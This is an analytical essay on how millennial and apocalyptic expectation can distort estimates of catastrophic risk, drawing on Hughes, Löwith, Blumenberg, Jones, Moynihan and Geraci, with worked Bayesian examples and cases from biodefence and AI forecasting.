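# Separating evidence about catastrophic risk from apocalyptic and utopian expectation

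## What millennial thinking is and how it can distort a risk estimate

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end or change completely and that a perfect one will take its place. Historians have studied it mostly in Christian movements that awaited the return of Christ, but similar expectations appear in other religions and in secular politics. Some scholars now find them in forecasts about technology. People who estimate the chance of a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI) are familiar with these expectations too. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes argued that they bias people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks. He thought that people who know the usual forms of millennialism have a better chance of separating a grounded estimate from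 its "psycho-cultural baggage".

The same text can contain both a forecast and a story of salvation. *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems able to work out novel insights. The wording is loose, but readers can check the prediction because it names a year and a kind of event. Altman also looks forward to a 2030s of wildly abundant intelligence and energy, in which people could in theory have anything else. The essay opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing comes back, and Altman names no observation that would show whether humanity had crossed one.

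The prediction for 2026 came true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof a day later, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, and AI had helped to solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September. The prediction's success is a good reason to take Altman seriously on what AI systems can do. It is a much weaker reason to expect general abundance, which also depends on energy, factories and government. Altman himself makes good governance a condition and wants the safety problems solved first. The prediction's success is also not evidence either way about whether anyone passed a point of no return in June 2025.

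### Risks, grounded estimates and calibration

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that does serious harm on a global scale. The lower boundary is vague, but an influenza pandemic that kills ten million people would count even if some regions escaped, while an earthquake that kills ten thousand would not. Existential risk is narrower and means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Black Death and the two world wars were global catastrophes but not existential ones, because humanity recovered from them.

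A grounded estimate gives the probability of a defined event by a defined date, with reasons that others can check and that new evidence could change. Estimates of asteroid risk can come close to this. If craters show that objects of a certain size have hit the Earth about once every thousand years, with no trend, then the chance of a hit next year is about 0.1 per cent, and anyone who doubts the figure can check it against the craters. Nobody has a comparable record for attacks with engineered viruses, still less for machines more intelligent than people. People estimating these risks have to rely on analogy and on what seems plausible to them, which can easily be shaped by an inherited story about how the world ends.

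A risk estimate needs more than an event and a date. Financial Express' *AI and 2030* (2026) reports two estimates. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction caused by AI within the next decade. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at effectively zero. The estimates are technically compatible despite their apparent conflict, because the first covers ten years and the second about four. But readers can't tell from the numbers alone why either man holds his view or what would change it.

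Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Take a forecaster who gives each of 50 events a 20 per cent chance:

- If 10 happen, the rate is 10/50 = 20 per cent, and the forecaster is well calibrated.
- If 2 happen, the rate is 2/50 = 4 per cent, and the forecaster has overstated the risk fivefold.

Nobody can keep such a tally for human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave no one to record it. A bias in estimates of extinction risk could therefore last for decades without producing an error that anyone would notice.

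### Hughes's account of millennialism

Hughes made his argument in a chapter of a collection on catastrophic risks and in an Oxford lecture, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008). He begins with research on how cultural outlook affects people's view of ordinary hazards, such as handguns and mobile-phone radiation. He argues that a deeper set of habits affects how people view threats to the whole species. In Europe, India and China over several thousand years, he finds people expecting the old world to fall, a redeemer to cast down the wicked, and the righteous to inherit what comes next. Medieval French peasants left their fields to follow would-be prophets, and Chinese rebels followed men who claimed to be Maitreya, the coming Buddha. Hughes also includes revolutionary socialism and fascism, arguing that they made the same promises in the name of science, the people or the state.

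He sorts the varieties by how much they leave for human beings to do, and takes his labels from Christian theology.

Premillennialists believe everything will get terrible before the perfect age arrives, and most of them think people cannot change the timing or the result. In the Christian version, which rests on the Book of Revelation, the Antichrist presides over the Tribulations, God rescues the righteous in the Rapture, and Christ returns to judge everyone and reign on earth. Believers can only save souls in the meantime. Hughes's secular example is a reading of classical Marxism in which capitalism first impoverishes the workers of the world and then unites them through its own impersonal workings. Revolutionaries only have to explain to the workers what is happening.

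Amillennialists believe the great event has already happened, or is happening now through some movement or institution, however bad the world still looks. Following Augustine, the early Church made a version of this view official doctrine. It taught that the kingdom of heaven grows slowly in the hearts of believers in a world under the Church's rule, and that Christians should not try to work out the date of the end. Hughes gives the secular example of communists abroad who believed Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China was a paradise that all humanity would eventually share.

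Post-millennialists believe the perfect age depends on particular human achievements. Christian campaigners against slavery and alcohol hoped their reforms would build the kingdom of heaven on earth and so hasten Christ's return. Hughes reads Marxism-Leninism similarly, as holding that history is more or less on the workers' side but that they may wander for centuries unless a revolutionary vanguard leads them.

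Marxism thus appears under all three headings. This is defensible, because Hughes is sorting beliefs about human action, and Marxists have disagreed about that. But the sorting depends a lot on the judgment of the person doing it, since Hughes gives no rule that would lead two readers of the same manifesto to the same label.

Hughes also distinguishes utopianism, the belief that history is heading inevitably to a wonderful outcome, from apocalypticism, which is millennial expectation of a bad outcome, either a cataclysm or the end of history. Thinking that something very bad may happen does not make a person apocalyptic in this sense, since most millennial stories put very bad events just before the very good ones. Even Ragnarök, the Norse tale in which gods and humans are defeated, ends with a new earth and a few survivors living in peace. According to Hughes, the idea of a final cataclysm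 with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, and the list of ways it might happen has kept growing in the nuclear age.

Hughes takes his contemporary cases mostly from technology. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this break "the Singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045 and welcomes it, because he thinks people will merge with the machines. Hughes sees a resemblance to the Rapture in versions where early adopters ascend and everyone else is left behind. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, looked at similar trends and in 2000 called for a worldwide, voluntary end to work on the genetic, robotic and nanoscale technologies that he thought most dangerous.

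Hughes observes that Kurzweil and Joy share assumptions about which technologies are likely and how soon they will come, but disagree about whether the result will be paradise or ruin. Something besides the technical premises must account for the difference. It could be millennialism, but people who agree about the technologies can also disagree, for ordinary reasons, about how well laboratories and governments will handle them.

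### Four ways for a judgement to go wrong

Hughes draws four "dysfunctional" forms of millennialism from this history. A numerical example, which is not his, shows where each one can distort a risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century if nobody acts, and a prevention programme would cut that chance by a fifth, to 4 per cent, removing one percentage point of risk.

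Utopian optimism, which Hughes calls the manic error, distorts the probability estimate. An optimist who puts the danger at half a per cent will think that the same programme removes only a tenth of a percentage point, and will probably not fund it. Optimism can also distort timing. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict an escape into electronic form expect it within their own lifetimes.

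A recent statement shows how hard it can be to separate a forecast from utopian expectation. At the White House in September 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-term outcome of AI and robotics, with better medical care for everyone than the richest people get today. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, lists conditions that would have to be met first, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots, far more automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy. If five independent conditions each had an 80 per cent chance, all five would come true only about a third of the time. Musk said "most likely" and not "certain", so he does not fit Hughes's strict definition of a utopian. But he gave no probability for any of the steps in the reported remarks, so hope could easily have influenced his estimate.

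Apocalyptic pessimism, the depressive error, makes the probability estimate too high. Someone who puts the danger at 50 per cent will credit the programme with removing ten percentage points of risk, and may take money from work on other dangers to pay for it. This error also distorts estimates of timing. Followers of William Miller, a nineteenth-century American lay student of the Bible, set specific dates for the Second Coming that passed without event, though churches they founded survive today.

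Fatalist passivity distorts the estimate of how much good action can do. A fatalist might accept the 5 per cent figure and still believe that no programme can change it, which would make prevention worthless. This mistake also makes the forecast wrong if the programme is going to run, because the right figure is then 4 per cent. Vinge makes a fatalist claim when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he supports it with an argument about competition between states and firms. But a few pages later he allows that people are free to set the initial conditions, and compares them to whoever starts an avalanche, so his fatalism is only partial.

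Messianism is a mistake about who should act. The messianist credits one leader, group or project with the whole reduction in risk and discounts everybody else's contribution. Hughes's later example was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which under Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from hostile ones. Hughes called this magical thinking. The Institute's supporters could answer that a hard technical problem sometimes does depend on a few specialists, which Hughes's definition doesn't rule out.

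Correcting a distorted risk estimate would solve only part of the problem, because a fatalist or a messianist can judge the danger accurately and still respond to it badly.

Hughes argues that all four errors lead people to underrate collective political action. Optimists think it is unnecessary, and fatalists think it is useless. Even messianists, he writes, want public approval for their own mission and have little interest in winning support for a policy. People who are impatient with slow, uncertain politics can then come to favor authoritarian leaders or violence.

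Millennial thinkers also divide society into friends and enemies of the coming order. They may see a believer who has strayed as worse than an open opponent, because he could mislead the faithful. Hughes's examples include the mass deaths at Jonestown, the Oklahoma City bombing and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. He expects more violence wherever believers assign particular scientists or firms a special role in the story, as the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski did with individual engineers. He thinks rules for a whole field of technology are safer and more accurate than singling out scientists or firms, since any laboratory might do good or harm.

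Hughes's claim about the neglect of politics is hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter. He credits millennial hopes with helping to mobilise medieval peasant revolts and the American civil rights movement, both large-scale collective political action, and post-millennialists by definition think that human effort matters. He could reply that he means only the dysfunctional forms of millennialism. But if neglecting politics is part of what makes a form dysfunctional, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

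### The case of bioterrorism

Hughes's most concrete example of fear distorting priorities is American spending on biodefence. During the 1990s, officials learned more about the Soviet Union's former biological weapons programme and began to worry that terrorists would engineer new diseases. The Clinton administration and Congress started large preparedness programmes, although public-health advocates such as the journalist Laurie Garrett warned that the money would do more good against naturally emerging infections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration focused even more on bioterrorism, which Hughes considers less likely and less lethal than threats such as pandemic influenza. He attributes this partly to millennial expectations among the religious right and secular neo-conservatives, and partly to lobbying by biotechnology firms. He qualifies this conclusion with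 the word "arguably".

Biodefence did receive far more money than lung infections. *Lung Infection* reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent $1.63 billion of its roughly $28 billion on biodefence in 2004 and $287 million on lung infections. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts total federal investment in civilian biodefence research between 2001 and 2014 at around $79 billion. In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter protesting that biodefence was drawing resources away from other work. The critics counted 457 grants for research on disease-causing microbes outside biodefence in the years after 2001, down from 627 in the late 1990s.

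NIH (2005) disputed the charge, saying that without the biodefence money it would have received $1.5 billion less in the 2003 budget year. Both sides may have been right. New money can increase total funding while the number of other grants falls, because scientists move towards the topics it pays for. Some of the spending also served purposes Garrett cared about. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public-health laboratories, describes a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill of January 2002. The bill set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, including disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity, and many state and local laboratories bought equipment and hired staff.

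The argument is weakest on motive, because officials in 2001 were responding to a real attack. Someone had sent anthrax spores through the American mail, and *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) reports 22 cases and 5 deaths. (This is James M. Hughes, a public-health official, not the sociologist.) Those five deaths are enough to explain alarm without apocalyptic belief, but they can't settle how much to spend on defending against an attack that might kill millions.

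*Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that in 1998 President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism and then pressed for stronger defences. This fits Hughes's view that stories influence policy, although the plans covered pandemic influenza too. But the paper also notes that the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 passed by nearly unanimous votes, which is hard to explain by the influence of the religious right and the neo-conservatives.

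A smaller example from Hughes supports his argument better. In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy jointly condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as instructions for terrorists. By the following year, an NIH team had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. The vaccine was a benefit to weigh against the danger, though it does not prove that publication was safe.

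### What Hughes leaves open

Hughes does not estimate how likely any of these catastrophes is. He says that fear of a nuclear war that ends civilisation has a factual basis that fear of a prophesied supernatural event lacks, and he accepts that a realistic assessment may justify great optimism or great pessimism. Dread was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and hope was understandable when the Cold War ended. Some individuals do change history, and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. Each of his four warning signs can therefore accompany a correct judgement, and two people may accept all four and still disagree about whether a given forecast shows any of them.

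He also doesn't want to get rid of millennial feeling, which he thinks is inevitable and sometimes useful. It comforts people with hard lives and can push slow institutions to act, and he counts the Year 2000 computer bug repair as one of its successes. His remedy is a habit of self-questioning, which he compares to cognitive therapy.

The chapter is an interpretive essay and contains no measurements. Hughes does not compare the estimates of people with strong and weak millennial beliefs, or check which forecasts came true. His account also allows for error in both directions, so a high estimate can be read as apocalyptic and a low one as utopian, and hardly any estimate could count against it. To learn whether these stories change estimates, in which direction and by how much, researchers need other evidence: the record of past warnings, experiments that change the story while holding the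 facts fixed, surveys of what people believe, and forecasts that have been scored against outcomes.

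## Whether a religious origin or shape counts against a forecast

Hughes treated the resemblance between old prophecies and modern forecasts as a warning sign of bias, but other people use it as an accusation. The historian Thomas Moynihan reports in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, and that commentators have described the dispute between those who want to speed up AI and those who want to pause it as a religious schism. The accusers imply that a forecast shaped like a religious belief is probably false. Whether that follows depends on whether a belief's history can be evidence of its truth or falsity.

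### Progress as a disguised faith

The scholarly version of the accusation began as an attempt to explain fascism and communism. The political theorist Ben Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, traces it to Eric Voegelin, whose book *The Political Religions* came out in Vienna in 1938, the year Nazi Germany invaded Austria. Voegelin thought people long for perfection, and political movements offer it when religion loses its influence. In his view, the medieval hope for a perfect empire survived in Marx and Engels's account of history, in the Third Reich and in the fascist "third Rome".

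The English historian Norman Cohn came to a similar view by studying medieval and early modern movements. His book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) is about movements that awaited a messiah or a perfect age between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. *Millenarians, Totalitarians, Utopians*, a review of the book in Dissent, describes these movements as playing a crucial part in the peasant and artisan revolts of Germany, France, Bohemia and the Low Countries. Cohn closed by comparing them to modern revolutionaries, who he thought had the same fantasies of a last war against the powerful and a world without selfishness, but without the supernatural element.

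The German philosopher Karl Löwith made a much broader claim, which also covered the ordinary belief that the world is getting better. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short preview of his 1949 book *Meaning in History*, he starts with the Greeks, who expected the future to resemble the past. The historian Polybius saw constitutions grow, decay and return in a natural cycle. He admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, after the fall of Carthage, that Rome would one day meet the same end. The Hebrew prophets, by contrast, read the past as a promise of something still to come, and Christian writers placed all of history between the Creation and a final judgement.

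Löwith places the modern change between Bossuet and Voltaire. In 1681 Bossuet, a French bishop, published the last great history on the Christian plan. Voltaire set out to continue it, but by 1756 he had written a refutation that put human reason in the place of God's will. He still kept the idea that history as a whole is moving towards a fulfilment, an idea Löwith found in no Greek thinker. Löwith concluded that modern people who believe in progress "are still Jews and Christians", even if they hardly think of themselves that way.

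Löwith's evidence is that a religious idea came first and a similar secular idea followed it in the same culture. Even if he was right that belief in progress descended from a religious idea, the world might still be getting better. Cohn could likewise be right about the fantasies of revolutionaries, and a particular revolution could still happen when they predicted. Using the history of a belief to cast doubt on its truth requires a further argument.

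### The debunking argument

A debunking argument supplies that step. The person making it explains why people hold a belief, then points out that the explanation would work equally well if the belief were false. Moynihan calls this "genealogical undermining" and thinks it was Löwith's broad aim.

Suppose an inherited story about the end of the world leads 30 in every 100 people to expect a catastrophe in their lifetimes, whether or not one is coming. A survey that finds 30 such people in 100 is then no evidence of danger, however sincere and intelligent they are, because it would have found the same number in a safe world. The survey would be informative only if the number varied with the danger, say from 30 in a safe world to 60 in a dangerous one.

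The same reasoning applies to agreement among experts. Ten specialists who reach similar estimates from separate evidence support each other, but if all ten absorbed the same story when they were young, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. Moynihan adds that when an idea was popular in a culture long before anyone examined it critically, part of its present appeal probably comes from something other than its merits.

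This is a serious argument, but if it succeeds, it only removes other people's belief as evidence. Someone who put a danger at 2 per cent before hearing what others believed should return to 2 per cent, not drop to zero. The argument also doesn't affect reasons that outsiders can check for themselves, such as the number of craters left by asteroid impacts.

The debunker must also show both that the inherited story produced the belief and that it would have done so even if there were no danger. Most of the replies to Voegelin, Löwith and Cohn concern the first claim.

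### Shklar's and Blumenberg's replies

The political theorist Judith Shklar rejected the comparison in a 1965 essay, *The Political Theory of Utopia*. As Jones explains, she thought millennialism required a promise of eternal salvation, which communists did not make. She believed historians of ideas usually get closer to the truth by drawing distinctions than by looking for continuities everywhere.

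This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "millennialism". Hughes's definition requires only that a perfect world follow the present one, and many communists expected that. But Shklar's distinctions matter a great deal for anyone who wants to use the poor record of religious prophecy as evidence against a secular forecast. A preacher who works out the date of the end from scripture has used no information about armies, harvests or diseases, while a Marxist who predicts that capitalism will impoverish the workers has made a claim about wages. If wages rise, the Marxist's prediction fails for economic reasons, and the preacher's failures were poor evidence that it would.

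The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983) asked in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, what people must prove when they call a modern idea "secularised". He took his standard from governments' seizure of church property. To prove such a seizure, one must identify the property and show that the Church was its rightful first owner and that somebody else took it. Blumenberg wanted similar proof for ideas, and he did not think Löwith had provided it for progress.

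His main objection is that the two ideas differ in content. Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, is about an event that breaks into history from outside, while people who believe in progress extend into the future something that human beings are already doing. Christians also mostly dreaded the end by the time the idea of progress emerged, and the early Church had long before begun praying for the end to be postponed. It is hard to see how that dread could have turned into confidence about the future.

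Blumenberg could also point to other sources for the idea of progress. Astronomers had learned that their measurements became more accurate as the span of observations grew. Scientific method let people contribute to a body of knowledge that none of them could complete alone. In the seventeenth-century "quarrel of the ancients and the moderns", writers denied that Greek and Roman literature had set a permanent standard that nobody could equal.

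Blumenberg made fun of colleagues who found secularised religion everywhere. They had traced the university examination to the Last Judgement, the dandy to the Christian saint, and *Robinson Crusoe* to the Puritan's spiritual diary. He admitted that silly examples do not refute the method, but they show that it needs rules of evidence, because an ingenious reader can apply it to almost anything.

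Blumenberg argues that theories of progress so often sound religious because progress took over a role that Christianity had created and could no longer fill. He calls this "reoccupation". The first Christians expected the end within their own lifetimes. When it did not come, Paul and John taught that the decisive events had already happened, and the Church settled into a world that was evidently going to last. It still offered an account of all history, from beginning to end, and so taught Europeans to expect one. Modern thinkers who gave up the Christian account felt they had to replace it, and they used the idea of progress to do so. They turned the modest observation that astronomy and a few other fields were improving into a law of history as a whole.

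Blumenberg also thought that people often use the word "secularisation" as a weapon, because it suggests that the modern holder of an idea stole it and has no right to it. Jones's example is the philosopher John Gray, whose book *Black Mass* (2007) finds destructive utopian hopes in Jacobins, Bolsheviks, Nazis, Islamist terrorists, American neo-conservatives and almost every prominent supporter of the Iraq War. Gray applies the label to so many opponents that readers learn little from it about any one of them.

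Löwith still has defenders, such as Tomasz Detlaf, whose *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique* answers Blumenberg's charge of "substantialism", roughly the assumption that a fixed religious content persists underneath its modern forms. But someone judging a forecast does not have to settle what happened in the seventeenth century. Blumenberg's account is more useful to them than Löwith's because it separates a sound idea from people's attempts to make it explain too much. For example, readers can accept Altman's forecast about AI systems without accepting his story of where history is going.

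### Caves in Afghanistan

Jones tries to save the study of secular apocalyptic thought by making it stricter. His best example is President George W. Bush's speech of 7 October 2001 announcing military strikes in Afghanistan. Bush warned that "the terrorists may burrow deeper into caves and other entrenched hiding places". Bruce Lincoln, in *Holy Terrors*, and later the political theorist Alison McQueen, read this as a coded reference to a passage in the Book of Revelation, where kings, generals, rich men and slaves hide in caves from the anger of God. Lincoln also heard a reference to King Herod's massacre of the children in Bush's phrase "killers of innocents".

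Jones thinks the sentence probably referred to actual caves, because the Taliban hid in them and Bush wanted to say that hiding would not work. Caves are also far less familiar as apocalyptic images than the plagues, the two beasts or Christ's thousand-year kingdom, so they would make a poor signal even to religious listeners. Jones accepts that politicians sometimes send coded messages, but in the convincing cases the people who designed the message later admitted it, or the speaker had a record of saying similar things more openly. Lincoln and McQueen offered neither kind of evidence.

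Jones argues that such readings rest on a familiar logical mistake. They start from the premise that a text influenced by an apocalyptic tradition will contain similar images, and conclude that the tradition must have influenced any text that contains them. By the same logic, a wet driveway would prove that it had rained, when a sprinkler could have wet it. War produces burning cities and people hiding underground, so a text can describe them without drawing on Revelation.

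Jones makes the same complaint about McQueen's reading of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Hobbes described life without government as a violent "state of nature", and McQueen believes he drew on the apocalyptic writing of his day. Hobbes knew that writing and argued against it, but in describing the state of nature he named other sources: the peoples of America, the early inhabitants of Germany, and Cain's murder of Abel. He had also translated Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, which is full of catastrophe. He may still have drawn on apocalyptic writing without saying so, but the text can be explained without it.

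Jones proposes that scholars claim apocalyptic influence only when a secular thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Friedrich Engels, an atheist, passes this test because he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation, and interpreted Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Altman's phrase "event horizon" would not pass, since it comes from physics.

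The rule will miss people who absorbed apocalyptic ideas without knowing it or without saying so. Jones accepts this limitation. He concludes only that nobody can know whether the people the rule leaves out were influenced. He also thinks scholars should be careful with a label that makes its target look irrational, which is a fair point when the target is a living scientist who has issued a warning.

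Even when religion clearly influenced a forecast, a debunker still has to show that the forecaster would have made it whatever the facts were. Engels admired Müntzer, but he might have predicted revolution because of what he knew about industry and then found a hero to go with his conclusion. Debunking his forecast would require evidence that, for example, he kept repeating it while the conditions he had named for it disappeared.

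### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, Moynihan argued that extinction is a modern idea, distinct from the religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes a moral order by punishing the wicked, rewarding the righteous, and revealing that history had a purpose. Extinction ends moral order, because the only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear while the physical universe continues.

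If Moynihan is right, the debunking argument is weaker against forecasts of extinction. The inherited story includes a judge, some survivors and a new world. A scientist who fears that an engineered virus could kill everyone expects none of these, so the story does not easily explain the fear. Hughes also placed this fear in more secular times. The argument applies better to forecasts that promise a chosen group will escape or a perfect age will follow the disaster.

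Moynihan still thinks the distinction is real, but he now believes that remnants of the old expectations can contaminate the modern idea. He suspects that he let this happen at the end of his book, in passages about the mind's eventual triumph over nature.

Moynihan finds several echoes of Christian thought in writing about AI. Late medieval theologians worried about a God of unlimited power whom no human standard could bind, and some discussions of superintelligence concern a similar being. The hope that an AI with the right aims would answer every question and end all disagreement resembles the Christian hope for a thousand years of happiness on earth. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has drawn a longer list of parallels. Moynihan insists that none of this shows that the danger from AI is unreal, and he thinks the danger is a reason to be especially careful about distortions.

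Moynihan also gives the example of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great feeling about the eventual heat death of the universe, as though it made all human effort pointless. Moynihan thinks a person can feel cheated of eternity only if he still half expects it. He may be right about Russell's feelings, and Russell might have inherited the belief that nothing matters unless it lasts for ever. But the example also shows the limits of contamination, because the physics of heat death does not depend on that feeling or belief.

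Forecasts of catastrophe can be separated into parts in the same way. Religious expectation is most likely to have shaped the parts that the evidence does not support: a single decisive moment, a date within the forecaster's lifetime, or a final state that will never need revision. Removing those parts may leave an ordinary claim about a dangerous technology. Moynihan adds that critics who expose other people's secular religion often assume they have none of their own. That assumption is unlikely to be true if they grew up in the same culture.

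### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without considering the reasons for it. Blumenberg gives an unusually pure example from Tertullian, an early Christian writer. Tertullian cared more about the source of a statement about the nature of the soul than about whether it was true. He thought it better to stay ignorant than to learn from philosophers something that God had not chosen to reveal.

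Blumenberg also repeats an ancient story that the Greek physician Hippocrates invented medicine by copying down tablets that people had left in temples describing how they were cured. Jakob Brucker, an early historian of philosophy, suspected that enemies of Hippocrates and of doctors in general had made this up. The story works as an insult only on listeners who commit the fallacy, because the remedies would have cured just as many patients if Hippocrates had copied them.

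The origin of a forecast does matter when readers have only the forecaster's word for it. A patient who has only a chemist's assurance that a drug works would do well to ask how the chemist reached that conclusion, and whether he has said the same about every drug he ever made. The patient would have little need to know what inspired the chemist if he could see the results of a trial. Warnings of catastrophe often come with reasons that most readers cannot judge, so it is reasonable for them to consider what other beliefs and predictions a warning is associated with. They then need some idea of how much those associations should lower their confidence in it.

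### How much an apocalyptic style should lower an estimate

Whether a religious origin or shape counts against a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a forecast has that origin or shape if it is true, divided by the probability that it does if it is false. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 2 per cent of warnings of a certain kind are true, and that an apocalyptic style, with talk of final days and a chosen few, appears in 90 per cent of the false warnings and 60 per cent of the true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60/90, or 2/3. Among 10,000 warnings, the numbers are as follows.

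| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Apocalyptic style | 120 | 8,820 | 1.3% |
| Plain style | 80 | 980 | 7.5% |

A reader who learns only that a warning has an apocalyptic style should therefore lower the probability from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because odds of 2 to 98 multiplied by 2/3 are about 1.33 to 98. The style counts against the warning, but it removes only about a third of the estimated risk. A prevention programme that would cut the danger by a fifth now removes 0.27 of a percentage point instead of 0.4. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, that difference would rarely settle whether to pay for the programme.

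A plain style is more informative in this example because it is rare among false warnings. It nearly quadruples the probability. It would soon become less informative if forecasters knew this, since anyone can remove references to the final days from a report.

The style would be strong evidence against a warning if true warnings hardly ever had it. If it appeared in 9 per cent of true warnings and the same 90 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio would be one tenth and the probability would fall to about 0.2 per cent. But the gap may not be so wide, because people who see a real disaster coming also use the strongest language they have, and in Christian cultures much of that language comes from the Bible. The style could even count in a warning's favour if real danger made people more likely to write this way. For example, if it appeared in 60 per cent of false warnings and 90 per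 cent of true ones, the probability would rise to about 3 per cent.

Researchers could try to measure these rates for disasters that leave survivors. They would need a large collection of old warnings, both true and false, and judges who scored the style without knowing what happened next. Judges who knew the outcome would tend to see failed warnings as prophecy and accurate ones as foresight. Jones's rule of counting only explicit references would help, since readers can agree more easily on whether a text mentions Revelation than on whether it has an apocalyptic mood.

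Readers can also count the same evidence twice. People often choose a low starting probability, such as 2 per cent, because false alarms have been frequent in the past. If nearly all those alarms were apocalyptic in style, the starting probability already reflects the style, and a reader who lowers it again for that reason has gone too low.

The same test applies to optimistic forecasts. Suppose that one in ten grand promises about a technology comes true, and that 80 per cent of the broken promises and 50 per cent of the kept ones include talk of a new age for humanity. A promise that includes such talk then has about a 6.5 per cent chance of coming true. Anyone who gives warnings less credence because they resemble the Book of Revelation should do the same with promises of universal abundance, which resemble its final chapters.

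Confident dismissals should be tested in the same way. A commentator might dismiss 95 per cent of false warnings as doomsday-cult thinking, but also 90 per cent of true ones. His dismissal should lower a 2 per cent estimate of the risk only to about 1.9 per cent, however often he turns out to be right. Jensen Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so listeners should ask whether he would have dismissed the danger even if it were real. People who dismiss every warning because things have always worked out are relying on the faith in progress that Löwith traced to the prophets.

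## What close readings and fieldwork find in technological prophecy

Anyone who wants to discount a forecast because its style is apocalyptic must first show that the style is apocalyptic. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism with popular science books about robots and AI, and many later critics of AI forecasts borrow this comparison. He named three main features of that apocalypticism and found all three in the books: alienation within the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies.

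His ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. Most of the modern ones are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) lists his principal texts as Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both expect people to "upload" their minds, which means copying the pattern of a brain into a machine that then carries on as the same person.

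| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil powers make good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die |
| New world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Machine bodies at first, later only virtual ones |
| Guarantee | God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress in computing |

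The match extends to the resurrection of the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil think future minds could simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil also called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Jones wants to see an explicit reference to apocalyptic ideas before anyone claims they had an influence. Kurzweil's remarks come close to that, but a new religion need not be apocalyptic.

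Other writers on Geraci's list fit less well. Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and David Levy does not say clearly whether people will upload themselves. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity. He thinks the connection is clear in hindsight, but hindsight makes it easy to find a precedent for almost any hope. His evidence of influence would be stronger if he had listed the features first and then found them in books he had not yet read.

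He says several times that the religious promises matter whether or not they come true, because they affect how the public thinks about robots and which research gets funded. He does not claim that the forecasts are false.

### Whether the pattern brought readers and money

Geraci surveyed hobbyists through robots.net and other outlets and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of these books, though people who answer a survey on a robotics website are probably keener readers of them than most. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. By contrast, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that books on the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

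In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine with a circulation above 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. Geraci still counts the report as evidence of influence because the editors considered the subject worth debating. By that standard, a hostile article supports his case as much as a friendly one. The contributors' timescale now looks too long, at least for mathematical reasoning, although mind uploading has not been achieved.

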